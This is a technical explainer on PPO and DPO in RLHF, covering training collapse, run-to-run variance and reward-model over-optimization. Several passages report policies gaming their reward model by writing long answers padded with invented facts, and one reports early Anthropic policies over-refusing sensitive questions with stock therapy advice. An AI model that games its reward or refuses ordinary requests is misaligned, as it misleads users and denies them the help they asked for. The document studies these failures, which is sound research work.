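# Instability and training collapse of PPO in RLHF, and the variance it causes between runs

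## How PPO and DPO train a model, and what differs between two runs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates new answers and trains on the scores, or rewards, that the second model gives them. Many developers have used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last stage, though it has a reputation for instability. Two PPO runs with the same data and settings can produce very different results. Some runs end in training collapse, a lasting loss of answer quality that can begin even while the measured reward is still rising. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without reinforcement learning, and was proposed partly to avoid this instability.

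Comparing PPO and DPO requires measuring how good each method's successful runs are, how often its runs fail, and how much its runs differ from one another. An average over several runs mixes these three together.

### From demonstrations to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Developers then keep two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, which further training will change. The other is the reference model, which is frozen and used for comparison. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, an action is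 the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take the fine-tuned model, remove its last layer, and attach a new layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. They train it on pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

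where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss 1.31. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so developers commonly shift the scale until the human-written demonstrations average zero.

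Training the policy on this score alone would let it drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. According to Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the penalty keeps the policy's answers near those the reward model has seen and stops the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering.

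The training code applies the penalty token by token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example in which three tokens have log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87 under the reference model, and −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23 under the policy after an update. The differences are −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. Suppose the reward model scores the whole answer 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The score is added only at the last token, so the three rewards are about 0.017, 0.002 and 0.368. The penalty slightly raises the reward for a token that has become less likely and slightly lowers it for one that has become more likely. On average over the policy's own samples, the reductions outweigh the increases.

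Besides the policy, the reference model and the reward model, PPO needs a value model, or critic, which predicts from a partly written answer the reward still to come. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF that each of the four models takes about 14 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters, or 56 gigabytes in total, before counting the working memory that training needs. Training updates the policy and the value model and leaves the other two frozen.

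### One PPO update, in order

The settings below come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.

At the start of each update, the policy writes one summary for each of 512 posts, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each token when sampling it. The reward model scores the finished summaries, and the reference model computes probabilities for the same tokens. The program then combines the scores and probabilities into per-token rewards, as described above.

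The program then has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. A summary may run to 53 tokens and gets a single score at the end. PPO works with the advantage of each token, meaning how much better things turned out than the value model predicted just before that token. The usual estimate comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

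$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \quad \text{with} \quad \delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + r_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before token $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 in this setting, so late rewards count in full. The one-step prediction error $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction after one more token, plus any reward for that token.

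As an example, an answer has three tokens and a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The value model predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.3 before the third, so the surprises are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 0$ these are the advantages, and the second token's is negative because the prediction fell after it. With $\lambda = 1$ each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, all positive. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Huang and colleagues used, the advantages are 0.74, 0.47 and 0.70.

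$\lambda$ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, errors in the value model do not bias the direction of the update, but each advantage includes the noise from every token sampled afterwards. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is much less noisy, but it is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. Schulman et al. considered bias the worse problem, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples it has. Even at $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimate relies on the value model more than one might expect. In a 53-token summary, the temporal-difference error at the last token is multiplied by $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07, when it is added to the first token's advantage. Early tokens therefore get most of their signal through the value model's intermediate predictions.

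Once it has the advantages, the program usually rescales them to mean zero and standard deviation one, and then updates the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability ratio, the token's probability under the policy now divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximize

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

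with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2, so that the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2. Sampling is slow, so Huang and colleagues pass over each batch four times. On the first pass every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping does nothing. It begins to matter as later passes carry the policy away from the version that wrote the batch.

The same passes also train the value model by reducing the squared error between its prediction and a target. The target is the advantage plus the model's own earlier prediction, which amounts to an improved estimate of future reward. The program then discards the batch, the updated policy generates a new one, and the cycle repeats. A full run of a million summaries takes about 1,950 cycles.

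### What clipping does to a single token

The minimum in PPO's objective makes the clipping asymmetric. The table shows this for $\epsilon = 0.2$, advantages of +1 and −1, and three ratios.

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two | Push on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | up |
| +1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
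| +1 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.2 | −1.25 | down |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | −1.2 | −5 | down, four times as hard as at 1.25 |

A good token (advantage +1) that has already become 25% more likely contributes no gradient, because the objective is flat there. The same holds for a bad token whose probability has halved. A token that has moved the wrong way still contributes a gradient, so the update raises the probability of a good token at ratio 0.5. In the last row, a bad token that has become five times as likely contributes −5 to the objective, and nothing caps that term. Its gradient correctly lowers the token's probability, but a handful of such tokens can dominate a batch.

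Clipping helped when Schulman, Wolski and their co-authors tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, using three seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) for each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, but −0.39 without clipping or any penalty, which is worse than acting at random.

Clipping removes the incentive for a ratio to leave the interval, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. All tokens share one set of weights, so updates for other tokens can still change a clipped token's ratio. Optimizers with momentum can also keep changing it, because they carry over part of earlier updates. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that a small step can move a clipped ratio further out whenever the overall gradient agrees in direction with that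 token's own unclipped gradient. Over a million samples on standard control benchmarks, they found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost every task, some ratios exceeded 4, although the clipping range ended at 1.2. In language models, Hugging Face measured ratios from 0.40 to 1.81 early in training with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. OpenAI's original code gave 0.74 to 1.23 on the same data, and the difference arose because two software libraries put a small constant in different places in the optimizer's formula.

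Even when a token's ratio stays in range, it is a poor measure of how much the rest of the distribution has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, so PPO doesn't clip the change, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although barely 1% of the probability has moved. They argue that PPO limits changes to rare tokens too tightly and changes to common ones too loosely, and that the loose limits risk instability.

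PPO's clip applies to each batch separately, with every ratio reset to 1, so ten batches that each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 multiply it by 6.2 in total. Only the KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point over a whole run, and it discourages divergence without capping it. At $\beta = 0.05$, a KL divergence of 20 subtracts one point from the reward. If the same change in the policy raises the reward model's score by two points, the objective still increases.

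### DPO: the same objective without the loop

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same objective, reward minus KL penalty, and used the fact that its ideal solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. The formula is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Solved for the reward, it becomes

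$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \quad \text{with} \quad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

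This is the reward model's loss with $\beta h(y)$ in place of the score. Here $h(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value when each answer is given a 50% chance of being preferred.

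DPO uses only two of PPO's four models, because it has no separate reward model and no value model. It also doesn't estimate advantages or use clipping. Training resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed file of pairs, with no sampling. This makes DPO an offline method, whereas PPO is online and learns from answers the policy has just generated. Later offline preference methods such as IPO, KTO and SimPO change the loss but still use fixed data.

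Online training creates a feedback loop in PPO. If an update makes the policy worse, that policy still generates the next batch of training data, and the value model has to predict rewards for unfamiliar text. DPO avoids this loop by training on a fixed dataset, but its loss therefore can't register changes in the answers the policy generates. The loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. Huang and colleagues saw the log-ratios of both answers generally decline in their DPO runs. DPO and RLHF provably share the same ideal policy, but neither is guaranteed to reach it from a finite dataset.

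### What a reported score measures

"Accuracy" means different things in experiments on these methods. In some studies it is the share of questions that the trained model answers correctly, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. Others report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or another language model prefers the model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher, so it measures the reward model used in training, not the trained policy.

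A model's accuracy at ranking answers cannot be converted into a win rate. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models that Huang and colleagues trained matched human preferences on 68.9% of validation pairs, while summaries from their best policy of that size beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as judge. DPO policies ranked the validation pairs less accurately than ordinary reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds, but a DPO policy could rank existing answers poorly and still write good ones. A win rate also depends on the opponent. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

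### Four things called variance

The reinforcement learning literature mostly uses "variance" for noise in the gradient estimate within a single run. Each update takes its direction from a limited batch of sampled answers, and another batch would have given a somewhat different one. The parameter $\lambda$ controls this noise. Larger batches also reduce it, in proportion to their size, and Lambert counts them among the easiest ways to stabilize RLHF.

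"Variance" can also mean the spread of rewards that one reward model gives to different answers at one moment. Huang and colleagues report both this and a spread between runs in one table entry, which gives the standard deviation of the scores from their 1-billion-parameter reward models as 1.657 ± 0.086. The 1.657 is how much scores vary from answer to answer, and the 0.086 is how much that figure varied among four reward models trained with different seeds. Reading 1.657 as the instability between runs would overstate it by a factor of nearly twenty.

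A finite test set also adds noise to the measured win rate. A model that would win 70% of the time over unlimited prompts usually won't win exactly 350 out of 500. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true win rate and $n$ is the number of test prompts, or about two percentage points here. This noise would exist even if training always produced the same model, and more test prompts reduce it.

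Run-to-run variance is the spread of final results across training runs that use the same recipe, and measuring it requires training more than once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolates it by changing only the seed between runs, with the data, settings and benchmark fixed and the model always choosing its most likely next token at test time. The variance from training was roughly twice as large as the variance from sampling test questions. If a study trains each method once and computes error bars from its test set, those error bars cover only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

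The meaning of a plus-or-minus range depends on whether the researchers repeated the test questions, the training, or both, which the sign alone does not show. The 85% for InstructGPT has a range of ±3 points, but it compares one trained model with another, so the range cannot include differences between training runs.

Run-to-run variance is hard to measure, partly because scores fluctuate from one saved checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore averages the last several checkpoints of each run before taking the standard deviation across runs. A more common problem is having too few runs. With five, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a third even if results are normally distributed, and they aren't when a method occasionally collapses.

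### Where the differences come from

Researchers repeat a run by changing its seed, but seeds control different things in different studies. A seed can change the order of the training examples and the starting weights of new layers. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it starts out identical in every run that shares that model. A reward model's output layer, however, starts from random numbers, as do some of the small matrices added in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged.

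*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of starting weights and data order separately in a model of 300 million parameters, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation in final loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two effects were independent and their variances added, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. It seems that any small disturbance is enough to make a run diverge from the others, after which further disturbances add little. These models were trained from scratch, and fine-tuning may behave differently, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on the language model BERT in which both sources also contributed to the spread after fine-tuning.

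PPO samples answers during training, which adds a source of variation between runs that DPO lacks. OpenAI's early RLHF code, as Hugging Face documents it, gave each of eight parallel processes its own seed so that they would generate different answers. One different token changes the rest of the answer, its reward, the resulting update, and therefore every later batch.

Two runs with identical seeds can still differ slightly. Computers round each sum, and graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of the result. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) states that rerunning its software with identical seeds reproduces the data exactly but may produce slightly different weights. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of such variation on single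 GPUs, lists communication and synchronization between GPUs as possible further causes. Large PPO systems have another source of numerical differences, because they often generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. Qi and colleagues found that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, especially for rare tokens. The ratio in PPO's objective can then differ from 1 before any training has happened.

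Studies that report results from "different seeds" may therefore have varied different things. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, the seed changed the starting weights but, through an oversight, not the data shuffling, and the paper presents its standard deviations as a lower bound. For RLHF, it matters more which stages a study repeats. Huang and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model, the reward model and the policy for each of four seeds, so their spread includes differences between reward models. A study that trains one reward model and repeats only PPO would leave out those differences.

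Fewer things can differ between two DPO runs. If every run starts from the same fine-tuned model and trains all its weights with dropout (randomly switching off units) disabled, only data order and hardware arithmetic can differ. This is a reason to expect DPO runs to agree more closely than PPO runs, but a weak one, because data order alone produced almost the full spread in the pre-training experiment.

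## Reward rises while answers get worse: a 2023 study of a 7B model

In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance documented PPO training in which the reward kept rising while the answers did not improve. Their 7-billion-parameter policy came from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it on a million instruction examples, then ran PPO on 28,000 prompts: 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 tests of whether the model would avoid harmful answers. They sampled answers in batches of 128 and updated the models in batches of 32, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model. The reward model had learned from 30,000 comparisons by hired annotators.

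Under a plain version of PPO, the curves developers usually watch looked healthy, as the training loss stabilized and the reward rose. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it had started from, the higher rewards did not correspond to better answers. The team called this "pattern collapse" because the policy had settled into a few kinds of answer that earned abnormally high scores.

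### How the policy exploits the reward model

Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people. The Chinese model tended to give higher scores to much longer answers that contained invented facts. For example, it gave a higher score to a biography of the gymnast Zou Kai with the wrong birth date and birthplace. The English model gave lower scores to answers in which the language model admitted that it lacked information.

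Such errors do little damage while the policy rarely writes the answers they affect, but PPO makes those answers more common. Suppose the policy writes a long answer padded with invented detail, and the reward model scores it above what the value model predicted. The advantage is positive, so the update raises the probability of the answer's tokens. The next batch contains more answers like it, and the most extreme score highest, so the policy soon writes answers longer than any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, even past the length people prefer. Once nearly all the sampled answers follow the pattern, PPO has few others to reinforce instead.

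Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had run into a similar problem at Anthropic. Many of their early policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to flat refusals being easy to learn and already scoring very well for harmlessness.

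PPO's losses don't show whether answers are getting worse, because they depend on the reward model's scores and settle whether or not those scores are right. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared good and bad policies to find measurements that differed between them. The collapsed policy wrote longer answers, its KL divergence from the reference model had grown, and its perplexity had fallen. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A policy that repeats a few patterns would be expected to have low perplexity on its own answers. The distribution of rewards kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse.

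The team could use these signs to spot a serious deviation promptly, but they found it hard to tell which of two similar models was better. Response length and perplexity shifted in much the same way early in training under every variant they tried, including those that stayed stable. They thought this might reflect a bias in the reward model.

### Which fixes delayed collapse and which lasted

The team then changed one part of PPO at a time.

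| Change | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards | Same course as plain PPO |
| Reward normalization and clipping | Rescales rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then caps them | Stable for a time |
| Advantage normalization and clipping | Does the same to the advantages | Similar, but the cap is harder to choose |
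| Different clipping ranges for the probability ratio | Changes ε in PPO's objective | Little effect |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of each gradient | No clear difference |
| Value-model pretraining | Trains the value model before the policy begins to change | Steadier start |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for keeping its token choices varied | Lasting, but only with exact tuning |
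| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | Charges the policy for moving away from the reference model | Lasting |

Reward clipping can delay collapse without preventing it. With a cap of 0.3, an answer scoring three standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one scoring 0.3 standard deviations above it. This removes the extra incentive for extreme scores, but an overrated answer still gets more reward than an average one, so the policy keeps drifting. In these runs the monitored measurements kept rising, and the team concluded that longer training would probably end in collapse too. Looser caps gave higher rewards late in training and moved the policy further from its starting point.

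The entropy bonus kept training stable when its settings were right, but changing its clipping threshold by 10% made training fail. The team saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty and recommended the penalty. With the penalty's weight at 0.05, answer quality improved considerably while the policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed close to zero. They also tried measuring PPO's probability ratio against the frozen reference model instead of a recent version of the policy. Combining this with the KL penalty made training more stable than the penalty alone, but the final policy was worse.

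Pretraining the value model addresses a different problem, inaccurate advantage estimates early in training. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score finished answers, but it has to predict scores from unfinished ones. Until it adapts, the inaccurate estimates push the policy in inconsistent directions. A bad value model can ruin a run by itself, but even a good one predicts the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones.

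The recommended recipe, PPO-max, combines several of these measures. It normalizes and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, then subtracts the KL penalty. The value model starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. PPO-max also clips gradients and the value model's loss, keeps a small store of recent answers to train on, and adds some ordinary language-model training to preserve general skills. The team ran it for 10,000 steps without a collapse.

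On prompts testing for harm, annotators preferred the English PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 5%, with the rest ties. On requests for help, they preferred PPO-max in 44% and the fine-tuned model in 30%. Language understanding declined on C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exams, but mixing in pretraining text made the decline smaller. The team wrote that they had aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

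Zheng and colleagues do not report repeating any configuration with different seeds. They repeated the GPT-4 comparisons several times, which checks the consistency of the judging but not of the training. Their study shows that plain PPO can collapse and that the KL penalty can prevent it in this setting, but it does not estimate how often plain PPO collapses or how widely successful runs differ. The large difference between plain PPO and PPO with the KL penalty probably reflects a real effect. The sensitivity to a 10% change in the entropy setting is harder to interpret, because a new seed with the old setting might also have failed.

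Later models have also collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, describes early collapse in RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A set of stabilizing techniques, including a KL term, extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The developers reported benchmark scores for the best checkpoint before each collapse, so the scores don't reflect how the runs ended.

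### The scaling laws for over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how real quality changes as training raises a reward model's score. Human judgements at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they used PPO to train a policy against a proxy, with no KL penalty, and took the gold model's score as the true one.

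The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the curve for PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the gain erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the formula can then be written as

$$R(d) = \beta d\,\big(1 - \log(d/d^*)\big)$$

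The gold score returns to its starting value at $d = e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a run's gold score peaks at step 1,000, it would therefore fall back to its starting value at about step 2,700, when the proxy score would be higher than at any earlier step.

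The formula also suggests how over-optimization could widen the spread between runs. If two runs follow the same curve and stop at 0.9 and 1.1 times $d^*$, their gold scores differ by less than 0.1% of the peak gain. If they stop at 1.9 and 2.1 times $d^*$, the same gap in distance produces a difference of 14% of that gain, because the curve is flat at the peak and steep beyond it.

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. This supports the Fudan team's later explanation for their collapsed policy.

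Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

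Over-optimization also occurs without reinforcement learning. The same experiments included best-of-*n* sampling, in which the unchanged starting model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. This method has no value model, yet its gold score also rose and then fell as *n* increased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO and related offline methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. A PPO run that collapses this way has failed partly because of its reward model, so replacing PPO with DPO would not remove the risk.

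The 2022 laws did not give a clear rule for how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy is then at most roughly

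$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. If the policy has hardly moved, more data can't help much. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further movement can bring no more real gain and risks over-optimization. Data helps slowly: taking $p$ as 1, an increase from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6 and the maximum gain by about 11%.

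In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels used to train proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, these tests used best-of-*n* and a related reweighting of answers. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a developer could not take 10.3 as the stopping point for a PPO run.

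### Why the KL penalty looked critical in one study and negligible in another

Zheng and colleagues called the KL penalty critical to PPO's stability, but noted that Anthropic had reported no significant effect. In the Anthropic work, Bai and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and wrote that it probably had very little impact during most of training and might be unnecessary. They based this on the penalty's size, not on a comparison of runs with and without it. The KL divergence in their runs usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A 0.1 difference between two answers' scores corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5% for the higher-scoring answer.

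At the Fudan team's weight of 0.05, a divergence of 100 would lower the reward by 5 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.3%. The findings are therefore compatible, because a penalty can have a large effect even if one fifty times weaker had almost none.

Anthropic's runs may have worked with such a weak penalty partly because their reward models were better. Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against either a 52-billion-parameter reward model or one of the policy's own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one. The researchers had trained separate reward models on each half of their preference data, using one set to train the policies and the other to test them. The two sets gave similar scores early in training, but later the test models scored the policies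 lower than the training models did. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The Fudan reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 comparisons, so its policy may have needed a stronger penalty.

Some of Anthropic's runs also became unstable, and the researchers stopped them early. They found small models harder to stabilize. The point at which a team stops a run also affects how much restraint the policy seems to need, because a policy that has not yet reached its peak shows no over-optimization. Neither study varied the penalty, the reward model and the length of training together, so we don't know how much each contributes.

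Gao and colleagues did vary the penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance from that point was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other settings.

If the same holds for the Fudan experiments, the KL penalty kept training stable by keeping the policy where the reward model was still reliable, and a well-chosen early checkpoint of plain PPO might have been as good as a model trained with the penalty. The Fudan team argued that the best results should appear before the collapse, but they compared their finished models with the fine-tuned ones and with ChatGPT, so their published comparisons don't show whether this is so. Even if an early checkpoint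 were as good, the penalty would have a practical advantage, because choosing the right checkpoint requires reliable judgements of quality throughout the run.

Recent work suggests that a KL weight that works in one system may not work in another. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model and compares several answers to the same prompt. A KL weight of 0.001, which seemed negligible at Anthropic, made the reward level off early, and aggressive gradient clipping was used instead to keep training stable. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the rewards, the length of the answers and where the penalty enters the calculation.

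A strong penalty can also prevent real improvement. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies rewards from automatic checks, raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 in a test with 10 seeds. Training had been moving the policy away from the starting model's mistakes, and the penalty pulled it back toward them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy works better than weakening the penalty.

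Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a case where plain PPO succeeded without it on reasoning problems, using fixed rules to score the answers. Such rules are less prone to the errors of a learned reward model. The paper also argues that a KL limit does not correct a flawed reward, because the policy still maximizes the wrong score within a smaller range.

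### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and run PPO again. Bai and colleagues proposed this because their reward models had too little data on high-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$ if a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The second round would add $0.69\,\beta d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,\beta d$.

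In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe how retraining the reward model can also go wrong. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and the resulting data reinforces them. The reward is the true value of an answer plus an error, and PPO raises both without distinguishing them. The reward model then trains on the new policy's answers. Even if this corrects the error the policy has just exploited, the policy is already producing kinds of answers on which the reward model has little data and makes new mistakes. They call this alignment collapse. It develops over several rounds of retraining, whereas the Fudan policy collapsed against a single fixed reward model.

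The proposed correction accounts for how the reward model will change. One version compares an answer's score under the latest reward model with its score under the previous one. If the score has dropped, say from 4 to 3, the reward model had probably overrated that kind of answer, so the correction lowers its reward further. In simulations with five seeds, ordinary iterative training failed to reach the best outcome when the reward model was a very small neural network. A larger network mostly solved the problem, and keeping all the old training data also helped considerably.

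The test on a real language model is weaker evidence about PPO because it used one seed and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the best of eight sampled answers instead of using PPO. Excluding ties, the version that compares successive reward models won 55% of comparisons against ordinary training, but 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties.

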